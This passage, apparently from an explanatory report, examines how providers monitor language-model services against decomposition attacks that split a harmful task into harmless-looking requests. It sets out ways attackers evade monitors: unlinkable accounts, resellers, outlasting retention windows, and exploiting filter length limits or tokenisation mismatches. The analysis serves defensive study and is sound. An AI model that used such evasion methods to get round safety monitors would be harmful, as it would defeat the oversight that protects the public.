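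They then had language models rewrite the individual requests for harmless settings, and kept only the versions whose answers passed the same automatic tests. A matched benign request asks for the same working code as an attacker's request, but for a user who doesn't combine it with the other parts. The main experiment used the 91 tasks in which every step had at least ten such matches. These tasks had 365 steps and 11,393 matched benign requests in total.

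The number of benign requests the ideal defender had to block to stop every task on the first attempt depended on how the benign users were grouped. When all the benign requests for a step came from one recognisable group, the defender only had to block the first request from each unfamiliar group at one step per task. This blocked about 0.80% of the matched benign requests, or one for each of the 91 tasks. When every benign user also arrived through a new account, the defender had to block 1,998 benign requests, or 17.54%.

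The researchers also tried 800 random groupings between these extremes. The defender used a rule that treats unfamiliar groups as suspect, and was allowed to block 1% of matched benign requests. Attacks succeeded 80% of the time in the median grouping, and in 90% of groupings the success rate was between 36% and 91%. Some recognisable grouping therefore helps the defender, but often not enough.

The next test covered eight practical monitors, including versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor from Brown and colleagues. Each was allowed to block at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On the 21 tasks reserved for evaluation, the best policy within those limits left attack success at 97.64%. That policy kept a running summary of related requests and judged each new request against it.

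The researchers then replaced the monitors' imperfect judgement with an exact list of what each request provided. The table shows what the remaining errors depend on.

| Defender | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Best practical monitor within the limits | 97.64% | 0.64% |
| Exact list, with one record for all users | 0% | 22.34% |
| Exact list, with a separate record for each linked group | 100% | 0% |
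| Exact list, plus knowledge of who pools the answers | 0% | 0% |

(The third row comes from a different set of tasks, with the attacker using a new account for each request.)

The shared record mixes pieces requested by strangers, as a Magnet inventory covering every customer would. Separate records never contain enough pieces to raise an alarm. Only the last defender combines exactly the right requests, and it relies on information that no service has. A defender using the shared record also blocks more benign requests than the theoretical minimum because it has to act as requests arrive. With hindsight, a defender could stop every task in the same traffic by blocking 17.12% of the matched benign requests.

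### How much weight the figures can bear

The 97.64% result is less informative about real monitors than it seems because the adapted versions were weak. Those that relied on a language model for judgement used one with only 2 billion parameters and gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. A typical matched request was more than 6,000 characters long and began with background text, so the model almost never received the request itself. TwinGate received less than 5% of a typical request. After the researchers fixed TwinGate's input, it still blocked nothing within the limits, but they didn't rerun the full comparison with better versions of the other monitors.

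The results with an exact list are better evidence because they don't depend on a monitor's accuracy. They show that perfect recognition alone wouldn't solve the problem under the paper's conditions. How often real traffic meets those conditions is unknown.

All the tasks were synthetic programming exercises, and every one in the final set was known to work when split. Nearly half of the 491 screened tasks had failed at some stage even with no monitor. A real attacker would also face such failures, so the published success rates measure how well monitors stop attacks that would otherwise work, not the chance that an arbitrary harmful project will succeed.

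A monitor's success also depends on how many benign requests resemble the attack requests. On a separate set of tasks with more than eleven matched benign requests per attack request, every monitor within the limits left attack success above 99%. With one benign request per attack request, the best monitor reduced attack success to about 40%, apparently within the same limits. Many programmers need ordinary code that could also be used in an attack, but fewer people have an innocent use for some of the steps in making a weapon. A service may therefore have more room to act on requests about weapons than on requests about software.

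An operator could also object to measuring wrongful refusals only among lookalikes. If lookalikes made up 0.061% of benign requests, as in one simulation, the exact shared record would stop every attack while blocking less than 0.02% of all benign traffic. The researchers reject this overall rate as a measure because adding unrelated traffic lowers it without reducing the number of people refused. The rate can still help a company decide whether a safeguard is tolerable, but about a quarter of the people doing legitimate work of the affected kind would have a request refused. The calculation also assumes a complete list of harmful tasks and their parts, which no service has.

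The formula may also overstate the defender's strength because it counts each step as either released or blocked, when a model can refuse part of a request and answer the rest. In a test by Liao and colleagues, GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions from split tasks and fully refused only 2%. Its combined answers were still competitive with other models' in how much they helped a harmful goal.

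The largest uncertainty is which accounts belong together. Public conversation records don't reliably show this, and they don't show who pools answers elsewhere. The paper assumes the attacker can open as many unlinkable accounts as necessary. Some real attackers have tried this but left enough evidence to get caught.

### Evidence from real campaigns

OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses. The developer used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. OpenAI still detected the activity, banned the accounts and worked with a code-hosting company to take down the malicious software.

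OpenAI attributes the detection to its large-scale process for finding cyber abuse but doesn't explain how it connected the accounts. Some of the requests may also have been suspicious by themselves, such as one about exempting files from Windows' antivirus checks. The case shows that using a new account for each conversation doesn't guarantee secrecy, but OpenAI might not have found the developer if every request had looked like ordinary programming.

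Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges for distillation, a form of model extraction. Anthropic connected the activity through internet addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Accounts in one campaign also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

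The distillation campaigns needed enormous volume, which gave their operators many chances to make a mistake. The tasks in the matched-request experiment averaged four steps. Four requests from four accounts create no noticeable surge in traffic and few repeated patterns, so the methods that exposed the campaigns may not expose a small split task.

The campaigns also show that linked requests can come from unrelated people. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of other customers. A monitor that treated all the reseller's traffic as one user's could combine pieces that no single person held. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

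Linkage also helps investigators after an alarm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that connecting accounts and patterns of behaviour sometimes revealed links between activities that had seemed unrelated. But the 2026 edition notes that attackers seldom use only one platform. An attacker who takes some answers from another company's model leaves each provider with an incomplete record, however well it links its own accounts. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, which could fill some of the gaps.

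### Network scans from many sources

Network defenders have dealt with a similar division of work. In a port scan, someone probes a network to find which computers and services respond. In a coordinated scan, several computers each probe part of the network, and no field in their packets reliably links them to one another.

The detector in Gates's *Coordinated Scan Detection* looks for scans that fit together. It starts with sources that have each been caught scanning, then searches for a set of them that covers a large, continuous part of the network with little overlap, since an attacker gains nothing by probing the same place twice. It found the coordinated scan in 61 of 87 tests (70%) and identified every source in 47 of those 61. It also averaged about one false group per test.

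The detector worked without any evidence of who controlled the computers. It could do so because few honest users probe large parts of a network, which makes sets of scans that fit together unlikely to arise by chance. The argument about unlinkable accounts still applies to the matched-request experiment, where ordinary users asked for every piece of every task and unrelated people's requests regularly added up to a complete set.

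Gates's results also got worse as unrelated scans became more common. In the fitted model, with 50 sources probing two services, the detection rate was 80% or more only if the scan covered at least 68% of the network and the data contained at most 500 unrelated scans. The method also requires each source to look like a scanner by itself. A decomposition attack is harder to find because each request can look normal.

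### Why a new account proves little

In a Sybil attack, one party uses many false identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines this problem in peer-to-peer systems, where computers share work without a central operator. Such a system may store copies of a file on several computers so that no single one can destroy it. This protection fails if those computers are really one machine under several names.

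Douceur showed that, under realistic conditions and without a trusted authority to certify identities, participants can't reliably prevent one party from posing as many. A system can instead make each participant prove that it has some resource, for instance by solving a hard computational puzzle. But a participant with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest one can pass as ρ participants. The system also has to test everyone at the same time, or an attacker can use the same computer to pass one test after another and collect any number of identities.

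Having existing members vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If the system accepts anyone q members vouch for, q dishonest members can admit as many false identities as they like. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of 90 papers on the subject either proposed certification or offered no solution.

An AI company is better placed than a peer-to-peer system to link accounts because it runs the service and can require certification, so linkage is still possible under Douceur's result. The result does show that a separate account is poor evidence of a separate person unless the company relies on an authority, such as a government that issues passports, or makes each account hard enough to get.

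Internet addresses can act as informal certification because some organisation has to allocate them. Douceur warned that changes to such a system can weaken any security that depends on it, citing IPv6 privacy features that let computers choose part of their own address. A provider that links accounts by address faces the same risk.

### Making accounts harder to replace

Charging for accounts makes an attack more expensive and may reveal a payment method that several accounts share. The expense is a much better obstacle to distillation than to a small decomposition attack. If an account costs $20 a month, splitting a four-step task across four accounts costs $80, while a distillation campaign with 24,000 accounts costs $480,000 a month.

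Rate limits have a similar weakness. They slow down campaigns that need thousands of answers, but a limit on each account doesn't slow an attacker who needs only one answer from each. A waiting period, during which new accounts receive only limited help with sensitive subjects, could work better. Each replacement account would then delay the attacker, though honest newcomers would have to wait too.

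Identity checks provide stronger evidence because most people have few official documents. *Identity verification on Claude* says Anthropic may ask for a physical government photo ID and a live selfie before allowing access to certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. But according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said a July 2026 policy change concerned a small subset of users with flagged accounts, who could verify themselves as part of an appeal.

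OpenAI also lets one document verify only one organisation in any 90 days for access to its advanced models through its programming interface, according to 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* (2026), a Chinese news article. This partly addresses Douceur's problem of passing the same test repeatedly. Someone with a single document would need about nine months to verify four organisations, and OpenAI could link the four if it kept a record of the document.

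Identity checks affect privacy and still leave gaps. Several people can work together using their own genuine documents, and an attacker may use a stolen document or take over a verified account. The check also has to apply to every account that can obtain a useful piece of the harmful answer. If a service verifies only flagged users, an attacker whose requests all look normal never has to show a document.

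Resellers create another gap because the AI company may know the reseller but not its customers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), OpenAI planned, from 20 November 2026, to screen outside services that give users direct access to its models. Screening lets the company choose which businesses to trust, but it still depends on them to know their users, much as Douceur's participants depend on others to vouch for identities.

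### Vetted users and restricted tools

A service can also vet legitimate users and reserve its most sensitive help for them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels of access. Ordinary GPT-5.5 had standard safeguards. Verified security workers could get a version that refused fewer defensive tasks, such as analysing malware or confirming that a patch works. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive, was for specialised work such as authorised penetration tests, and came with stronger identity checks, more account controls and limits on approved uses.

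Vetting lets the service recognise legitimate specialists as a group, which was the favourable case in the matched-request experiment. The service can then be stricter with unknown accounts while refusing fewer of the people who need its help. Vetting doesn't help legitimate users who haven't applied or can't qualify, who may include students and independent researchers. It also makes a vetted account more valuable to steal. From June 2026, OpenAI required individual members with access to its most permissive cyber models to use phishing-resistant login protection.

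Access can be much narrower than this. In June 2026, OpenAI initially offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the Trump administration, while Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). A provider with so few customers can know each one, but most legitimate users get no access. OpenAI said this kind of government approval shouldn't become the long-term default.

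Restricting an AI agent's tools can help even when accounts can't be linked. The agent might be allowed to test only systems that the customer has proved they control, or to run code only in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to other systems. An attacker might still collect all the pieces but couldn't use the agent to carry out the harmful action. These restrictions don't help if the attacker can copy the agent's answers and use them somewhere else.

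## What memory costs in computing, false alarms and privacy

Vetting applies only to users who seek special access, so a service still needs monitors for everyone else. Monitors with memory use more computing than stateless filters and store some record of what people write. Their false alarms can leave an innocent user without an answer or an account.

### Rereading a growing conversation

Suppose a conversation has 40 turns of 500 tokens each. A filter that reads each turn once, by itself, reads 20,000 tokens in total. A monitor that rereads the whole history reads 500 tokens at the first turn, 1,000 at the second and 20,000 at the fortieth, which adds up to 410,000. With n turns of m tokens, the totals are:

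each turn once: m·n

whole history at every turn: m·n·(n + 1)/2

Rereading therefore takes 20.5 times as many tokens in a 40-turn conversation and 40.5 times as many in an 80-turn one.

The chatbot has the same problem, because it receives the whole history with every request. Providers deal with this by caching intermediate results from the earlier text and reusing them when the next request begins with the same text. A monitor with its own cache would process only the 20,000 new tokens, although each one would still require some computation on the stored results for everything before it.

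Caching preserves the whole conversation, but the cached results take up a lot of fast memory, so services soon delete them. OpenAI keeps them for at most 24 hours. Caching also saves little computation when a monitor compares separate sessions, because the sessions begin with different text.

A cascade starts with a check that uses little compute and rereads the history only when that check escalates a turn. If the first check reads every turn once and escalates one turn in ten, spread evenly through the conversation, the two stages together read about 61,000 tokens. But if the first check is stateless, it passes each letter of "maple" separately, and the better monitor never reads them. An operator could instead reread the history every fifth turn, which takes 90,000 tokens and may let an attack run for four extra turns.

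A monitor can also keep a summary of fixed length. With a 500-token summary, it reads about 1,000 tokens per turn, or 40,000 over the conversation, and writes up to 20,000 more updating the summary. The work per turn stops growing, but the monitor has to drop details before it's clear which ones will matter. If it leaves a stray letter M out of the summary at the first turn, it can't recover the letter when the other four arrive. A running risk score is an extreme case, because it keeps only one number.

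Token counts alone don't determine the monetary cost, because a small classifier costs much less per token than a large one, and a probe like that of Cunningham and colleagues adds almost no cost.

Rereading everything soon becomes impractical across sessions. A user with 50 conversations of this length has a history of a million tokens. Cross-session monitors therefore keep a small selection of messages or search for related ones. The cross-account search that Brown and colleagues tested added almost no delay to 99% of requests. Attackers can also fill a store of limited size, as happened with early network detectors.

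### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that reads more can still raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explained why this limits intrusion detection systems. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a test for it. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick.

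Axelsson then considered a small network with a few dozen computers that produce a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries, would account for 20 of them. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(¬I)·P(A|¬I)]

I stands for an intrusion, ¬I for no intrusion, and A for an alarm. P(A|I) is the recall, P(A|¬I) is the false positive rate, and P(I|A) is the precision.

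Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false positive rate must be as low as 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of intrusions, that share falls only to 58%. Raising the false positive rate to 0.1% reduces the share far more, to 2%, because the detector then produces about 100 false alarms a day alongside the two real ones.

Axelsson assumed that one security officer would handle the alarms and could tolerate about half of them being false. Nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would already have lost faith in a system with that many false alarms. Attackers can exploit this loss of trust, and Axelsson cites old advice that a burglar should break in during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

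The same calculation applies to chatbots. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful and a monitor catches 80 of them.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.05% | About 500 | 14% |
| 0.008% | About 80 | 50% |

Catching all 100 harmful conversations at the 0.05% false-alarm rate would raise precision only from 14% to 17%. Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused about 0.05% of live queries, but it covered only a narrow range of weapons questions.

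Precision depends heavily on the assumed number of harmful conversations. If there were 1,000 instead of 100, precision at the 0.05% rate would be about 62%. A monitor can therefore work much better on a group of users or a subject where attacks are more common.

### What a false alarm costs

Acting on every alarm is expensive when most are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies waiting-time policies, which are rules for how an operator responds to a detector's signals.

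Memory helps here because an operator can wait for a second alarm about the same user. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and the monitor flags 80% of attackers' conversations and 1% of everyone else's. After one alarm, the probability that the user is an attacker is 0.8%. After alarms in two conversations it is 39%, and after three it is 98%.

This calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. A security researcher whose work resembles an attack will probably trigger the monitor again the next day for the same reason, so three alarms may show only that the researcher is still doing the same legitimate work.

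The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. A refusal usually deprives an innocent user of one answer. Anthropic reduces this harm for Claude Fable 5 by sending some blocked requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions. That could still mean almost 50,000 sessions in a million, which might be tolerable if users get a weaker answer but not if they are banned.

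If human reviewers spend five minutes on each false alarm, 10,000 false alarms would take more than 800 hours of staff time and 500 would take about 42. Each review may also expose a private, harmless conversation to a stranger.

Automatic bans do the most damage. At 14% precision, an operator would ban about six innocent users for every attacker. Microsoft says its business customers typically get a chance to explain or fix a problem before it suspends them, except in severe or recurring cases. Google may also ask its cloud customers for clarification. An operator can set a separate threshold for each response, with a low one for a further automated check and a much higher one for a ban.

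An average false positive rate also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. Suppose security researchers have 5,000 of the million conversations and receive all 500 false alarms. Their false positive rate is 10%, while everyone else's is zero. Clinicians who ask about lethal doses or novelists plotting a poisoning could also get more than their share of false alarms. Kramár and colleagues' monitors already had this problem with harmless conversations about security.

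Memory can make false alarms worse. A stateless filter's mistake affects one message, but a stored false alarm can make the monitor more likely to flag whatever the user asks next.

### What companies keep by default

A monitor that compares sessions needs stored data, and the large providers keep it for different periods. By default, OpenAI keeps API users' prompts, replies and classifier results for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it. Google says the equivalent period for its Gemini API is 55 days.

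Other services keep text only after something looks suspicious. For most of its own models on Google Cloud, Google may store prompts for up to 90 days if a classifier detects suspicious activity. Large customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Microsoft samples prompts and replies when its system detects signs of abuse, and stores text only for human review. Its current policy gives no storage period, but a Microsoft employee told a customer it was up to 30 days (Singh (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*).

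Storing only suspicious text protects privacy but works poorly against decomposition attacks. By the time the fourth part of a task raises suspicion, the service may have deleted the first three, which looked harmless.

The records kept longest can reveal a user who repeatedly sends suspicious messages, but they too leave out messages that nobody found suspicious. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat as a violation, in either its consumer or commercial products, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. Google may keep copies of Gemini app chats that human reviewers have examined for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals, according to ConductAtlas' *Three-Year Reviewer Retention After Deletion*.

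### Zero-retention contracts and the strongest models

Businesses with confidential data can often get a zero-retention contract, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the company's existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately.

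This doesn't stop a monitor from reading a whole conversation, because the customer's program normally resends the history with each request. The provider mainly loses the ability to compare sessions. It may still be able to store a score, since OpenAI's contract terms exclude customer content from its logs and list classifier results as a separate kind of data.

Microsoft's equivalent, modified abuse monitoring, switches off storage and human review. Microsoft may still check text automatically as it arrives and limit a customer's access for recurring abuse. To recognise recurring abuse, it presumably keeps some record other than the text, such as a count of alarms.

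These contracts have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also tell a customer in writing that certain models no longer qualify for zero retention. It may then keep and read flagged content to investigate or prevent a severe risk, or keep content in encrypted logs that its staff can't normally review.

Anthropic made a broader exception for its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, it has required all prompts and replies to be stored for at least 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention. *Covered Models* applies the rule to every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos from 5 to 5.2, on Anthropic's own platform and other companies' cloud platforms. According to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can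 in cases such as an automated safety flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

Google also logs all prompts and replies for up to 30 days when its cloud customers use Claude Fable, Claude Mythos or several families of GPT models, unless the model's developer has approved an exemption. For a version of its own Gemini 4 Argon with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, it may keep logs for 30 days inside the customer's environment and turn them into "anonymized shingles". Shingles are usually short, overlapping runs of words used to find repeated text. They would help to find many variants of one jailbreak, but probably not the parts of a split task, which may share no wording.

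Many regulated businesses objected to Anthropic's rule. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts and control the encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this data and sends alerts to the customer's staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the service is free, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer. The system entered public beta in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention until they move to the new system.

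OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, also compares related requests in storage that the customer controls. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

| Arrangement | What remains after a reply | What a monitor can compare |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default for programmers | Prompts, replies and classifier results, usually for up to 30 days | Sessions within that period |
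| OpenAI, ordinary zero retention | No text, apart from the exceptions | The history sent with each request |
| OpenAI, Private Safety Processing | Text in storage the customer controls | Related requests |
| Anthropic, strongest models | All text for at least 30 days | Sessions and accounts within that period |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Text in the customer's cloud account | A rolling window of the customer's activity |
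| Google, Gemini API | Prompts, context and replies for 55 days | Sessions within that period |
| Google, most of its own cloud models | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days | Prompts that already looked suspicious |
| Microsoft, default | Samples of text after signs of abuse | Those samples, and patterns of alarms |

Customer-controlled storage suits a bank that wants to catch a rogue employee or a thief using a stolen login. It is less useful when the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then holds the evidence and, in Anthropic's system, receives the alerts.

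### The case for keeping conversations

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something. This is the basic argument for retention, and OpenAI and Anthropic both accept it. They differ mainly over who should hold the evidence.

Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. It also argues that espionage and extortion campaigns may be visible only across many requests. A monitor also needs a record of a customer's normal activity to notice that someone else is using a stolen login.

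In published tests such as Isak and Dressman's, monitors caught many more split tasks when they used evidence from several sessions. This supports keeping some evidence between sessions, but it doesn't establish that a company must keep every message or that 30 days is the right period. Anthropic reports substantial evidence of attempted misuse in its announcement but doesn't say how many attacks stored conversations helped it catch.

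Attackers can also wait out a fixed retention period. If someone sends the four parts of a task 31 days apart, a 30-day log never contains more than one part, and the whole task takes 93 days. Keeping data longer would force the attacker to wait longer, but it would also expose more of everyone else's conversations.

### The case against watching everyone

If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, 99.99% of the stored conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Many contain medical, legal or personal details that the user wouldn't tell another person. OpenAI has argued that conversations with AI deserve protection comparable to legal privilege, but it makes exceptions for automated monitoring of serious misuse and for human review of the gravest risks, such as threats to someone's life.

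Stored conversations can also leak or end up in court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026) reports that in 2025, during a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect zero-retention customers because it had never kept their data.

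The article also stresses the difference between a promise that employees can't read a conversation and a promise that the company's software can't. Software has to read the text to detect misuse, wherever the text is stored. Customer-controlled storage therefore reduces the risk that the provider will lose or disclose the data, but it doesn't stop the monitoring. Customers also have to trust the provider's definition of misuse, and the article criticises both companies for not publishing their specific criteria or enough technical detail. OpenAI has since released a technical paper on its system.

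Anthropic has already lost some business over data retention. According to the article, many companies declined to use Fable 5, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic predicted in an August risk report that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt the company if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

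Ordinary users have less bargaining power. Anthropic already kept consumers' chats before the June rule, and the new storage arrangements are for businesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's new system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans either. Large organisations therefore get the strongest protection, although private individuals may have as much to lose from exposure.

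### Legal limits on memory

Data-protection law restricts what a monitor may store but rarely sets an exact time limit. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a specific purpose for collecting personal data, to collect no more than that purpose requires, and to keep the data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires. The regulation's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but a company that relies on this must still weigh it against its users' interests. Information about health, religion and some other sensitive subjects gets extra protection.

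Storing an embedding or a risk score instead of the text reduces what a thief could learn, but the GDPR still applies if the company can link that record to a person. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a chatbot account might count as a significant effect for a programmer whose income depends on it, but probably not for an occasional user.

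Rules about where data is reviewed and stored can also affect monitoring. Microsoft uses reviewers in the European Economic Area for models deployed there. Customers who want OpenAI to store their data outside the United States need approval for one of its special retention arrangements, such as zero retention, so regional storage can leave a monitor with less history to check.

### Patterns without individual conversations

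A company can also study misuse without having staff read individual chats. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, has a language model summarise each conversation and leave out identifying details. It then groups similar summaries and writes a description of each group. It discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another automated check looks for private information in the remaining descriptions before analysts see them.

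Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that produced spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the pattern across the accounts did. To remove the network, Anthropic had to connect the pattern to particular accounts, so this use of Clio was less private than counting how many people ask for programming help.

The minimum group size protects people with unusual conversations, but it also hides small attacks. A spam network's thousands of similar requests easily exceed the minimum. A decomposition attack with four requests may not form a group, and if each request is placed in a large group of ordinary programming questions, the group's description won't show that one person made all four requests.

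## Where the comparison between packets and prompts holds and fails

Four related questions can go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary ones because they don't carry numbers showing that they belong together, as the packets of a TCP stream do. This is one reason the history of network security is more useful for some problems of chatbot monitoring than for others.

| Feature | On a network | In a language model service | Does the comparison hold? |
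|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inspected | A packet may contain only part of an attack | A message may contain only part of a request | Yes |
| Memory | The detector must eventually delete old data | The monitor must shorten, select or delete old messages | Yes |
| Interpretation | Detector and recipient may rebuild different data from the same packets | Filter and model may interpret the same text differently | Yes, though the causes differ |
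| Order | Each piece carries its position | The parts of a task have no numbers and may work in any order | No |
| What the monitor looks for | Often a known string | A meaning, and sometimes a purpose | No |
| Access to the recipient | The detector usually runs on a separate machine | The same company often runs the filter and the model | No, which helps the defender |
| Response of the recipient | A vulnerable program carries out the request | The model can refuse | No, which helps the defender |
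| Where the pieces come together | On the computer under attack | In the model, or outside the service | Only when they meet in the model |

### When the filter and the model read differently

A filter has to predict how the model will interpret a prompt, just as a network IDS has to predict how the recipient will handle a packet. If the filter and the model interpret the prompt differently, the filter can approve one request while the model answers another, which is the counterpart of reassembly ambiguity in networks.

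One cause is length. Hu and colleagues' detector, for instance, reads at most 256 tokens of each message, while the model it protects may read hundreds of thousands. Anything beyond the filter's limit reaches the model unchecked, just as a network recipient may accept a packet that the IDS rejects. The operator can give the filter a longer context, have it read the text in overlapping sections, or refuse input that it can't read in full. Reading in sections is the weakest option because the filter may miss a connection between distant sections.

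Another cause is the way software encodes text. Language models receive tokens instead of letters, and different model families split the same sentence into different tokens. A service may also clean up the text for the filter but give the model the original, or pass the model an image that a text filter can't read. To solve this, the operator has to ensure that the filter and the model receive the same material after the same processing, which resembles host-matched reassembly in network detectors.

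A difference in ability between the filter and the model is harder to remove. A small filter may be worse at chemistry than the model, handle fewer languages, or fail to follow an indirect reference. Network detectors had no real equivalent of this problem, because an IDS can put bytes in order without being as capable as a web server. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a filter and a model that receive the same input but reason about it to different depths. Its experiments identified harm mainly by keywords, so they are weak evidence of how much this difference matters.

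A filter that reads the model's replies can sometimes detect a split request that it missed in the prompts, since the model may reassemble the request as it answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that reconstruction attacks, which scatter a request through other material, often became detectable once the model began to reply, because the rebuilt request resembled the ciphers that their classifiers had already learned to block. A passive IDS also receives a server's replies, but these may not show how the server interpreted the request.

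### What theory says about weaker filters

Operators want filters to be much cheaper than the models they guard, so it matters whether a weaker filter can ever be completely reliable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models it can't. Their main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts before the model does, and it makes these assumptions:

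- Harmless prompts come from a source with so much variety that the filter can't simply memorise them, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- The filter's designers can test the model with as many prompts as is practical, but the finished filter can't use the model's internals.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

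Under these assumptions, for any such source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a second source whose prompts can make that model produce harmful output. No filter of this kind can distinguish these prompts from the harmless ones.

Ball and colleagues argue against using a stronger filter, because a filter as powerful as the model would leave little reason to use the untrusted model, and someone would still have to make the filter itself safe.

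The theorem proves that such a model exists, which is much weaker than proving that every model has this flaw. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that apparently artificial weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts. The attackers stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that experts had considered mostly theoretical. That is a good reason not to promise perfect filtering, but it doesn't indicate how often an ordinary filter will fail.

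Experience with real filters is more encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues built theirs from Claude Haiku, which is smaller than the model it protected, Claude Opus 4. It still made successful attacks rare and slow to find, though the theorem rules out a general guarantee that no successful attacks remain.

Ball and colleagues also prove limits on other designs. If the model and the attacker share a secret, even a filter with far more computing power than the first theorem allows can fail. This seems most relevant to a model that someone has sabotaged. A separate theorem covers filters that check the output, even those that use more computation than the model. It assumes that the harm depends on something in the outside world that neither the filter nor the model can calculate. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. The theorem matters less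 for instructions that an expert could recognise as dangerous by reading them.

A filter that rewrites prompts, much as a normaliser rewrites network traffic, is also subject to these limits. The proof for this case uses watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks that identify text as machine-written. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, then there is some model for which harmful prompts can survive a filter that makes only those edits.

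None of these proofs depends on splitting a request over several messages, so the limits they establish apply to stateful monitors that work from the text alone as well as to stateless filters.

### Exact strings and harmful effects

A program can check for "phf" without any information about how web servers work. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) explain in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* why a rule about harm is different. A simple program can always tell whether a text contains a phrase from a fixed list by reading each character once, but no filter can correctly apply a rule about what software will do when it runs to every possible piece of software.

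Adding a harmful action to the end of a harmless program creates a new program that is harmful only if the original one finishes. A perfect filter could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do. Amer and colleagues show that a filter that blocks every harmful program must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

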